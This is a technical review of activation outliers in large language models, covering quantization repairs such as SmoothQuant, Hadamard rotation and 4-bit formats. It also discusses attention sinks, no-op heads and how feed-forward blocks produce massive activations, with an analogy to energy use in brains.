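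Ahmadian and colleagues measured sensitivity to rounding, which is only loosely related to the number of outliers. No channel in any of their 6-billion-parameter variants met the 6.0 criterion of Dettmers and colleagues, and counts based on adjusted thresholds did not clearly predict which models lost accuracy. Strong weight decay does not prevent massive activations. Meta trained Llama 2 with the same weight decay of 0.1, and LLaMA2-7B still has an activation of 2,622. Later experiments examined the optimizer's role in producing outliers.

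### Moving the scale into the weights

Most models were already finished when these results appeared, so engineers needed repairs that required no retraining. Weights are usually easy to round because they have few extreme values. SmoothQuant exploits this by dividing each activation channel by a number and multiplying the matching weights by the same number. The product stays the same. For channel j, the number is

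sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

where max|Xⱼ| is the largest activation in the channel over a set of sample texts, max|Wⱼ| is the largest weight that multiplies it, and α sets how much of the difficulty moves to the weights.

Suppose that an outlier channel reaches 64, an ordinary channel reaches 1, and the largest weight in both is 0.25. With α = 0.5, the outlier channel's divisor is 8 / 0.5 = 16 and the ordinary channel's is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The activations now reach 4 and 0.5, so the outlier channel is 8 times as large as the ordinary channel instead of 64 times. The largest weights, which were equal, are now also 4 and 0.5. 8 bits can handle this moderate imbalance in both the activations and the weights.

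Xiao and colleagues found that a setting of 0.5 worked for all the OPT and BLOOM models, while GLM-130B, whose outliers are more severe, needed 0.75. When they moved all of the difficulty into the weights, rounding the weights failed instead. The divisions add almost nothing to the running time, because engineers can usually build them into the preceding layer's weights in advance. With SmoothQuant, models with up to 530 billion weights ran all their matrix multiplications in 8 bits with negligible loss of accuracy.

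### Rotating the channels

At 4 bits there are only 7 steps on either side of zero, and dividing the imbalance between activations and weights is no longer enough. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, instead mixed the channels together so that no single one carries the outlier. They used Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same magnitude and differ only in sign. For four channels, one such matrix is

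H = ½ ×
[1  1  1  1]
[1 −1  1 −1]
[1  1 −1 −1]
[1 −1 −1  1]

Take a token with the activations (64, 2, −2, 4). In 4-bit rounding, a step is 64 / 7 ≈ 9.1, and the token becomes (64, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying by H first gives

- first channel: (64 + 2 − 2 + 4) / 2 = 34
- second channel: (64 − 2 − 2 − 4) / 2 = 28
- third channel: (64 + 2 + 2 − 4) / 2 = 32
- fourth channel: (64 − 2 + 2 + 4) / 2 = 34

The step size is now 34 / 7 ≈ 4.9, and rounding gives (34, 29.1, 34, 34). Multiplying by H again undoes the rotation and returns about (65.6, 2.4, −2.4, 2.4). The three small activations keep their signs and roughly their sizes, and the total squared error drops from 24 to about 5.

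A transformer with RMSNorm allows this rotation throughout the residual stream. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before RMSNorm has the same effect as rotating after it, once the learned scale factors are merged into the next weights. Ashkboos and colleagues could therefore rotate the output of every block and build the reverse rotation into the weights that read it. The model has to compute only a few rotations inside the blocks as it runs. Before rounding, the rotated model computes exactly what the original does. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits, LLaMA2-70B kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tests, and simple rounding to 6 or 8 bits did not reduce accuracy.

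Rotation also shows how reducing rounding error can conflict with saving energy. A full Hadamard rotation of LLaMA2-7B's 4,096 channels would turn a single activation of 2,622 into one of magnitude 2,622 / 64 ≈ 41 in every channel. The sum of the squares would stay the same, but the sum of the magnitudes would rise from 2,622 to about 168,000. If activations used energy in proportion to their size, as firing rates roughly do in neurons, the rotated activations would use 64 times as much energy. Rounding becomes more accurate when activity spreads out, because its error depends on the ratio between the largest value in a group and the others. A limit on total magnitude instead favors a few strong signals over many moderate ones.

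Tokens with massive activations remain hard to quantize even after rotation. In *DFRot*, Xiang and Zhang (2024) found that Hadamard and random rotations reduced the rounding error of ordinary tokens about equally. For tokens with massive activations, random rotations greatly increased the error, while Hadamard rotations slightly reduced it. One likely reason is that a Hadamard matrix turns a single spike into values of equal size, which all fit the top quantization step, whereas a random rotation produces unequal values that fall between steps.

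Tokens with massive activations are often fewer than one in a thousand, yet they explained the whole difference in quality between random and Hadamard rotations. When LLaMA3-8B was quantized entirely to 4 bits, perplexity was 10.54 with random rotations and 8.20 with Hadamard ones. Keeping only those tokens in 16 bits, Xiang and Zhang reduced it to 7.83 and 7.82 respectively. Massive activations do cause serious damage in this setting, although a separate scale for each token had contained their effect before the rotation.

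### Where the repairs stand in 2026

*OSC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 8-bit quantization as widely adopted and outliers as the main reason 4-bit versions still lose accuracy. Newer chips limit this loss by dividing values into small groups, each with its own scale. The MXFP4 format uses one scale for every 32 values and restricts scales to powers of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses one for every 16 and allows finer scales. Both round the scaled values to an uneven grid (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign), which represents small numbers more precisely than equal steps would.

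A rotation helps less when the format handles outliers better. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a survey of 200 works, tested this on the inputs to one layer of a small Llama-type model. A rotation improved the ratio of signal to rounding noise by 6.2 decibels with equal 4-bit steps, but by only 2.8 decibels on the uneven grid, mostly because the ratio there was already higher before the rotation.

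Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, tested combinations of rotations, rounding methods and scales on six Llama and Qwen models. Rotating channels in blocks of 32 raised average accuracy by 1.17 points in MXFP4 but lowered it by 0.45 points in NVFP4. According to *FLAMIA* (2026), rotation hurts NVFP4 because the format's small groups already isolate an outlier, and a rotation spreads it into groups that had none. Rotation does not hurt NVFP4 in every case, however. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found that rotations matched to NVFP4's groups of 16 helped the paper's own rounding method, and some of Frumkin and colleagues' best NVFP4 recipes also include a rotation.

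Even the best 4-bit quantization methods lose some accuracy, and quantizing the activations seems to account for most of the loss. In tests by Frumkin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 85.4% on grade-school mathematics problems in 16 bits, 82.7% in NVFP4 and 79.6% in MXFP4. With the weights still in 4 bits but the activations in 6 bits, it scored 85.7%.

Other methods regroup the channels or process outliers separately in 16 bits. *OCGQuant* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) places each outlier channel in an NVFP4 group with 15 of the channels that have the smallest values, which lose little when rounded to zero. Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 6.75 with this method, 6.88 with SmoothQuant, 6.92 with QuaRot, 6.95 with plain rounding and 6.24 in 16 bits. Zhang and colleagues at Huawei send the worst channel in each group through a separate 16-bit multiplication, much as LLM.int8()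 did in 2022. They choose the channels in advance because searching for outliers while the model runs takes time. Qwen3-8B still lost an average of 2.19 points.

### No pressure on the weights

All of these repairs are applied after training. SmoothQuant and rotation change how a model represents its numbers but preserve the function it computes. Some rounding methods, such as the widely used GPTQ, adjust the weights, but only to reproduce the original layer's outputs as closely as possible, including whatever those outputs contribute to the outliers. No gradient from the rounding error reaches the blocks that produce the large values. The people who run the model have to accept lower accuracy or do extra arithmetic in 16 bits.

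Post-training quantization shows how much outliers harm a finished network's performance when its values are rounded, but it cannot affect whether outliers form, because training is already over. A brain's energy budget, in contrast, applies while the brain evolves and learns. The failure of 8-bit OPT models does not show whether OPT would have developed outliers if rounding had hurt its performance from the first training step.

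Deleting outliers damages a trained network, but this doesn't prove that a network needs them. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed two channels from BERT models after fine-tuning, scores fell by up to 44 points, but they fell by at most 2.9 when the models could still adapt to the removal. Fine-tuning on a single test is far easier than learning to predict text in general, so this is only weak evidence that a language model could learn without outliers from the start. A proper test needs to penalize outliers during training. According to Jokar's survey, some developers of large 4-bit models already do this by leaving out rotations and training the model with the rounding in place.

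## Attention sinks and heads with nothing to add, from 2023

In 2023 researchers began to explain how BERT's outliers are connected to its heads' tendency to attend mainly to punctuation and special tokens. Their explanation starts with the softmax function.

### How a head can add almost nothing

Because softmax weights sum to one, a head's output is always a weighted average of value vectors. Suppose a head finds the noun a pronoun refers to. When the current token is a comma, it has no noun to find, but it still averages value vectors, and the block still adds the result to the residual stream. The head can keep this addition close to zero by putting nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers call this a no-op, after the processor instruction that does nothing.

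Take a text of three tokens and a head whose values are single numbers: 0.05 for the first token, 4 for the second and 2 for the third. The output at the third token depends on the scores:

| Case | Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.02 |
| First token as sink | 6, 0, 0 | 0.995, 0.0025, 0.0025 | 0.065 |
| Second token relevant | 6, 12, 0 | 0.0025, 0.9975, 0.000006 | 3.99 |

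If all the scores are equal, the head adds 2.02, an average of values unrelated to the current token. If the first token, which acts as the sink, scores 6 higher than the others, the head adds 0.065. The head can still respond to a relevant token if that token's score exceeds the sink's by a similar margin.

If the sink's score is higher than each of n other scores by a gap g, the sink's weight is e^g / (e^g + n). To reach 99%, the gap must be

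g = ln(99n)

which is 5.3 for two other tokens and 12.9 for 4,095. Scores in LLaMA2-7B are dot products divided by √128, or about 11.3, so a gap of 12.9 means that the dot products differ by about 146. Cutting the leftover weight to a tenth adds another 2.3 to the gap. No finite gap brings it to zero.

The sink's value also has to be small. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that if a sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention and the head's output has a length of at most δ, the length of the sink's value is at most

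(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

where V is the length of the longest value. With 99% of the weight on the sink, a longest value of 4 and an output of at most 0.1, the limit is 0.14. The other values cannot cancel a larger one, because they have too little weight.

### Outliers at punctuation marks

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, used this reasoning to explain BERT's outliers. They fine-tuned BERT-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then recorded every value more than six standard deviations from the mean in the outputs of two late feed-forward blocks. More than 97% of these outliers occurred at periods, commas and the special token that separates sentences. The attention head corresponding to the channel with the most outliers gave almost all of its attention to the same kinds of token, and the values there were close to zero. On some texts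 it also gave a little weight to other tokens, and so updated only part of the text.

In a small vision transformer, outliers likewise occurred mostly at uninformative background patches, and a head in the next layer attended to the same patches. The head's values for these patches were smaller than for other patches, but not as close to zero as in BERT.

Bondarenko and colleagues propose that the outliers arise because some heads learn to leave a token unchanged by attending to common tokens that carry little information. In their account, this requires a large gap between the attention scores of those common tokens and the rest. Normalization shrinks large values before the head computes its scores, so the preceding feed-forward block has to produce a very large number to maintain the gap. Because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, the gradient keeps pushing the outliers to grow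 throughout training.

The last step resembles the hypothesis that values become extreme because nothing penalizes their size. But the push is roughly proportional to the leftover weight, so each increase of 2.3 in the gap cuts it to about a tenth. Normalization also limits the effect of a larger outlier. The four steps explain why a network would need a large value better than why it would need one in the thousands.

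The BERT measurements show only that outliers and no-op heads occur together. Models whose heads had another way to output zero, such as a gate, developed much smaller outliers, which is stronger evidence that no-op behavior causes them.

### Dropping the first tokens from memory

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens while it generates text, to avoid recomputing them. This memory grows with the text, and an obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the model kept the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

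The first four words of a book can hardly matter that much for predicting a sentence 60,000 tokens later. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but not those particular words. It needed them because removing a sink shifts its weight onto the other tokens. If we delete the sink from the second case in the three-token table, the other two tokens each get half the weight, and the output jumps from 0.065 to 3. In a real model, this happens in hundreds of heads at once.

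The size of the damage varied greatly between models:

| Model | No first tokens | First token kept | First four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Llama-2-7B needed to keep several of the first tokens in memory, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to training texts that did not all begin with the same token. With the first four tokens kept, models could process four million tokens or more without breaking down, although they could use only the text still in memory.

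As with the deletion of outlier channels, the experiment shows only that a finished model depends on its sinks.

### Heads that switch on and off

If a head uses a sink to do nothing on some inputs, it should do something on others. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found such a head in Llama 2-7B, described in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*. It attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text, but to many different tokens on code from GitHub.

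Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe an even simpler case in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token that marks the start of the text. In their example, the start token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest.

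Guo and colleagues reproduced this behavior in a model with a single attention head. They trained it on sequences of characters in which each character usually depended on the one before. But after any of three trigger characters, the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. The feed-forward block learned the usual transitions, and the head learned the copying. At all non-trigger characters, the head attended to the start token, whose value shrank during training. More attention to the start token made its value matter more, and a smaller value made the token a better target for unneeded attention, so the two effects reinforced each other. Guo and colleagues saw the same shrinking value in training checkpoints of the open language model OLMo-7B. Su and colleagues still list the details of this process and the appearance of sinks away from the first token among the gaps in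 the no-op account.

Some sinks carry information. In DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks with values less than a fifth of the usual size, mostly in early and middle layers. Another group, mostly in deeper layers, had values of normal size and added nearly the same vector to every token. Setting the small values to zero made little difference to the model's final output, but giving those sinks ordinary values disrupted it, as did removing the second group's contribution. We therefore cannot tell how many heads are idle from a high sink ratio alone. This evidence comes from image models without a causal mask, and the proportions in language models may differ.

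### When sinks emerge

Gu and colleagues trained a series of Llama-type models with about 60 million weights, changing one setting at a time. In the standard run of 20,000 steps, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then spread to 18% of heads. They appeared later and in fewer heads when the learning rate was low, and disappeared when the model was trained repeatedly on a small amount of text.

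The position of the sink depends on the training data. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved to the second token. When they put one fixed token in second or third place in every text, the sink moved there. In fully trained Llama models, a text that repeats a single token has no sink, because every copy has the same vector and none stands out.

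A token can be an attention sink even if its key vector has a small norm. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's keys and values both have much smaller norms than those of other tokens, but its attention scores are high because its keys point in nearly the same direction as most queries.

To test whether the sink's value matters, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. About 73% of heads then used this key as their sink, and none used the first token. The model had no massive activations, and its loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 for the standard model. When they instead fixed the extra value at a large size, most of the sinks returned to the first token. This is direct evidence that heads tend to use a sink that adds nothing to their output.

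They also tested the role of the sum-to-one rule by replacing softmax with the sigmoid function, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The sink ratio fell to 0.44%. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they again summed to one, the ratio rose to 30.24%. In a model with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention without this division reduced the ratio from 45.11% to 2.46% and prevented massive activations, but the loss was slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07).

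### A task that requires a sink

These experiments show what training tends to produce. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that softmax transformers need attention sinks to solve one particular task. Each sequence begins with a fixed start token, followed by ordinary tokens and one trigger token at a random position. Every token except the first carries random numbers. The model must output the average of all the token vectors so far, excluding the start token, at the trigger and zero everywhere else.

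The theorem covers a single layer of softmax attention and shows that attention on the start token approaches one as the model's worst error approaches zero. More precisely, for any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that if the worst error is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every ordinary token gives the start token a weight of at least 1 − ε.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that ordinary tokens kept a fixed share of their attention on one another. Their outputs must be close to zero, so the value matrix would have to map many ordinary tokens to nearly zero. Take two sequences, (start, z, trigger) and (start, z′, trigger), where z and z′ are two such tokens that differ in one number. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by (z − z′) / 2, but the value matrix maps both z and z′ to nearly zero, so the model's outputs cannot differ in the way they should.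 The weight the trigger gives itself can still vary between the sequences, but this changes the output along only one direction, and z and z′ can differ in another.

The result is weaker with several layers, where at least one layer must have a sink for at least one ordinary token, but the other layers need not have any.

ReLU attention solves the task without a sink. ReLU leaves positive scores unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At position i, Ran-Milo's version divides the result by i − 1, the number of tokens so far, excluding the start token. We can choose the model's weights so that a trigger scores every token except the start token as 1, and all other scores are zero. A trigger in fifth place then gives tokens two to five an attention weight of 1/4 each, which produces the required average. An ordinary token gives every token an attention weight of zero, so its output is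 exactly zero.

Ran-Milo also trained softmax and ReLU models on sequences of 16 tokens. Whenever the output had to be zero, the softmax model put nearly all of its attention on the start token, while the ReLU model put almost none there. The two models had comparable accuracy. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, only some heads had sinks.

A theorem about this task doesn't prove that language models need sinks, because it assumes layers of attention alone, without feed-forward blocks or a residual stream, and an error close to zero even in the worst case. The apostrophe head in Gemma resembles the task, but a language model can probably tolerate a head that adds a little noise. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) point out another strong assumption: any two tokens that occur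 together must sometimes occur in second and third place. They prove a more general version that instead requires conditions on the geometry of the token vectors, and they found that these conditions hold in several trained models.

The theorem also concerns attention weights, not the size of activations. In Ran-Milo's experiments, sinks formed even though the random contents lay between −1 and 1. A penalty on large activations could not remove the sink from a softmax layer that solves this task, but the theorem does not imply that the sink needs activations in the thousands.

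### Silence in a brain

A cortical neuron with nothing to signal can stay silent, which uses little energy and gives the neurons it connects to nothing to ignore. A softmax attention head has no silent state. It performs the same multiplications whether or not it contributes anything, and it needs a large gap between attention scores and a near-zero value vector to keep its output small.

Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start token. If attention used energy as spikes do, most of that energy would go to adding almost nothing. ReLU attention is more like a neuron, because a score below the threshold produces no output. This comparison is an inference, since none of these studies measured energy.

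It suggests that attention sinks arise mainly because the sum-to-one rule creates a need for them, rather than because activity is free. Since activity isn't penalized, models can meet that need harmlessly with constant attention and, in some models, with enormous activations.

### Keeping tokens distinct

The no-op account explains how a head avoids adding anything, but not why a model would benefit from so many idle heads. Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads keep tokens from becoming too similar. Attention mixes information between tokens, and repeated mixing makes them more alike. If each of LLaMA2-7B's 32 attention blocks halved the differences between tokens and nothing restored them, the differences would shrink by a factor of about four billion. The residual stream prevents such extreme shrinkage, but deep models can still mix tokens too much, as can models processing long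 texts.

To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the start token. The test has a weakness, because a model always trained with a start token may break without one. In one of their own small models, removing the start token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

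Their comparison of finished models avoids this problem. They counted a head as a sink if it gave the start token more than 80% of its attention on average. By this measure, 46% of heads were sinks in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. The mixing account predicts this increase, since the larger models are also deeper. Models with 120 million weights had almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens, and more when trained on longer texts.

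Súkeník and colleagues qualify the argument by showing that a head's value matrix and the residual stream can in principle counteract the mixing, even if attention is spread evenly. In the four language models they measured, this rarely happened, and more even attention usually made tokens more alike. But a head can also avoid mixing if each token attends only to itself, a pattern called diagonal attention. This pattern dominates in 9.5% of heads in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B.

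Sinks may be more common than diagonal attention because they require smaller weights. In a simplified case where each of n tokens has its own direction, Súkeník and colleagues calculate that the total size of the query and key weights is proportional to √n for a sink and to n for diagonal attention. For 4,096 tokens, this makes the sink's weights 64 times smaller. A sink only requires every token to attend to the first, whereas diagonal attention requires distinguishing each token from all the others.

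Weight decay penalizes this kind of size, and the training experiments fit the calculation. In Gu and colleagues' small models, 15% of heads had sinks without weight decay and 41% had them with a strength of 0.5. The sinks disappeared only at much higher strengths, which seriously harmed the model. In models with seven billion weights, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found 33.8% without weight decay and 46.0% with the usual strength of 0.1. Penalizing weights thus seems to encourage attention sinks, but penalizing activations need not have the same effect.

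*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) extends the mixing account to massive activations. In its analysis, sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and ordinary tokens. With massive activations fully suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector brought the attention sinks back. This suggests that massive activations serve partly to keep the sink's value vector small.

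### Favoring nearby text

Shangwen Sun and colleagues offer a different explanation. They observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, and suggest that the sink helps such heads ignore distant text when it is of no use. If so, a model that never has to predict from a short context should have less need for sinks. They trained versions of a seven-billion-weight model from scratch and changed which positions in the text counted toward the loss:

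| Positions in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Once short contexts no longer counted, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0% or less, and in most cases perplexity did not rise. This is hard to reconcile with the mixing account, which predicts at least as many sinks when a model trains only on long contexts. Maximum length also had little effect in the first three rows, whereas Barbero and colleagues found a strong one. Barbero's models were far smaller and were trained on a twentieth as much text. Their sinks were also rarest at 128 tokens, a length that Shangwen Sun and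 colleagues did not test.

Gu and colleagues found that sinks did not emerge when each token could attend only to a small window of recent tokens. This result is compatible with both accounts, because a small window limits mixing and also prevents attention to distant text, so a head would not need a sink for either purpose.

The largest activation rose as the sink ratio fell, from 3,818 in the standard model to about ten times that in two of the models with few sinks. The need for attention sinks therefore cannot be the only reason massive activations become so large.

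## Massive activations: what they do and how they are made, from 2024

Researchers changed massive activations in trained models to learn what the activations do besides supporting attention sinks. They also traced the activations back to the weights that produce them.

### Constants that the model depends on

Mingjie Sun and colleagues tracked massive activations through LLaMA2-7B on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. The activations first appear in the output of block 4, stay almost constant through most of the network and shrink over the last few blocks. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they occur only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

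The values of massive activations barely change from text to text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation is 1.1% of the mean. By contrast, an activation near the median in LLaMA2-7B averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than the mean.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues then altered the massive activations at the point where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They set them either to zero or to their averages over 100 texts:

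| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The perplexities are for Wikipedia text, and the accuracies are averages over five tests on which random guessing would score about 40%. Zeroing four massive activations was therefore enough to lower LLaMA2-7B's accuracy to about chance, while zeroing four activations of ordinary size did no harm.

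Massive activations in these two models work as biases, which are constants that a network adds regardless of its input, like b in y = Wx + b. Replacing a massive activation with its average, which removes any information it carries about the particular text, made no difference, but removing it entirely destroyed the model's performance.

The constant reaches other tokens through attention. Mingjie Sun and colleagues split the attention output into the spike tokens' contribution and that of all other tokens. The spike tokens' contribution was nearly identical at every later token and in different texts, so the attention block in effect adds a fixed vector. The no-op described earlier is the special case in which this vector is close to zero.

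They also suggest that the constant sits on the first token because every later token can attend to it, and on periods and line breaks because these carry little meaning. The model loses little by overwriting those tokens, and the first few blocks can pass on whatever meaning those tokens have before that happens.

If activity used up a limited resource, massive activations would be a wasteful way to store a constant, because a weight can hold one without any activity. Some models stop producing massive activations when designers give each attention head its own learned constant key and value.

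### Models that hardly need them

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. They put the special start token before each text, as is usual when people run these models, so LLaMA-2-7B begins at a slightly different perplexity. These are some of their results on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
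|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the massive activations to their means hardly changed any model's perplexity, so they are roughly constant in every model, but only some models depend on them. Model size does not explain the difference. In the Gemma 3 family, zeroing the activations ruined the 4-billion-parameter model but had little effect on the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter models.

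Owen and colleagues found one weak pattern. Zeroing massive activations tends to harm a model most when they appear suddenly, stay level and vanish suddenly. In Falcon-2-11B, which was harmed little, the values grow in several steps. The test zeroes them only where they first appear, so later blocks may have replaced them. Gemma-7B doesn't fit the pattern, because its largest values appear in the last layer, yet zeroing them was catastrophic.

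Some earlier generalizations about where massive activations occur also failed. Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models have none unless the text begins with the start token. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, they can occur on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold".

OPT-6.7B thus has massive activations that it could lose at once without measurable harm. Such values would be expected if nothing penalizes activity. LLaMA-2-7B is a harder case for the hypothesis because it uses the constant. The question there is whether the constant has to be so large.

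### Injected by one block, cancelled by another

Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared the residual stream with the output of each block. In LLaMA2-7B, block 4, a feed-forward block, adds the huge values to the first token's vector. Later blocks typically contribute a hundred to a thousand times less to the same channels, so the values barely change. Block 62 of 64 then cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3-14B, block 14 adds the values and block 79 of 80 cancels them. In some models, two or more blocks carry out one of these steps.

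The cancellation probably helps the model predict the second token of a text. A final RMSNorm comes just before the prediction, and if the massive activations remained, it would shrink the rest of the first token's vector almost to nothing. The model would then make nearly the same prediction after every first token. The residual stream still holds the rest of the vector in its other channels, so cancelling the massive activations lets the model use it.

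Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, traced the values back one step further, to the inside of the feed-forward block. They already appear in the product of SiLU(W_gate x) and W_up x, before W_down returns it to the residual stream. Each entry of that product depends on one row of W_gate and one row of W_up. Oh and colleagues identified the five largest entries in the relevant block and set the matching rows of both matrices to zero. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 41,000 weights, or 0.0005% of the model. They also tried the reverse, keeping those rows and zeroing all the others in the two matrices. The table gives average perplexity over three collections of text:

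| Model | Unchanged | Five rows zeroed | Only those five rows kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.22 | 122.74 | 20.95 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.43 | 7,707.05 | 6.89 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.61 | 1,134.77 | 5.81 |

Losing thousands of rows harms the two larger models less than losing five, so most of what this one block contributes to them appears to be the massive activations.

### How a feed-forward block amplifies one direction

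The SwiGLU formula shows how one block can produce such large numbers. Let x be a token's normalized vector, gᵢ and uᵢ the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up, and Dₖᵢ the weight in W_down that carries the i-th product to channel k. The block's output in channel k is

F(x)ₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ · SiLU(gᵢ · x) · (uᵢ · x)

For spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. Dropping it gives

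F(x)ₖ ≈ Σᵢ Dₖᵢ (gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) = xᵀUₖx, where Uₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ

This is a quadratic form, a sum in which every term multiplies two entries of x. Only the symmetric part of the matrix, Sₖ = (Uₖ + Uₖᵀ) / 2, affects the result. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions s₁, s₂, …, each with its own strength λ, called an eigenvalue, and the form becomes

xᵀSₖx = λ₁(s₁ · x)² + λ₂(s₂ · x)² + …

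In most channels, no eigenvalue stands out. In the channels with massive activations, a single one, λ★, is far larger than the rest, so that

F(x)ₖ ≈ λ★(s★ · x)² = λ★ d cos²θ

where θ is the angle between x and the dominant direction s★. The factor d appears because RMSNorm gives every vector a length of √d. (The paper's own last line omits the squares.)

Suppose λ★ is 2.56 and d is 4,096. A token whose vector lies at 60 degrees to s★ has cos²θ = 0.25, and the block outputs about 2,621 in that channel. For a vector pointing in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/4,096, and the output averages 2.56. The same weights produce an output about a thousand times larger for the first vector than for an average random one, although RMSNorm has made the vectors equally long.

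The large eigenvalue can be traced to the weights. For a few products, the entries in W_down are unusually large, and the rows gᵢ and uᵢ point in almost the same direction, so their product is close to a square. The affected channels also have nearly the same s★, so they respond to the same tokens. Each responds in proportion to its own λ★, so the ratios between their values should be fixed. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest two of the four values have a ratio of 1.69 and the other two have a ratio of 1.68, which is consistent with this.

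The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block multiplies its normalized vector by a fixed matrix:

Attention(x₁) = W x₁

W combines the value and output matrices of all the heads. No other token affects the result, so training can produce a matrix that turns almost any first token toward s★. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested seven models by putting every token in each model's vocabulary in first position, and at least 98% became spike tokens in each model. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens did. The exceptions are mainly rare characters whose embeddings hardly changed during training.

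Periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early blocks, which puts them in nearly the same situation as the first token. This explanation seems incomplete, because it should apply to every period, whereas in LLaMA2-7B only the first one carries massive activations. Mistral-7B complicates it further. In an example from Oh and colleagues, the first period triggered massive activations but an ordinary first word did not. When they put the start token in front, it triggered massive activations and the period no longer did.

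Models can produce massive activations without SwiGLU, so the quadratic form describes how Llama models make them but not how every network does. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained seven-billion-weight models with different feed-forward blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with the older GeLU design, which does not multiply two projections together. It was 688 when each feed-forward block was a single matrix and 637 when attention blocks replaced the feed-forward blocks entirely. These last two designs build up large values over several blocks instead of producing them in one.

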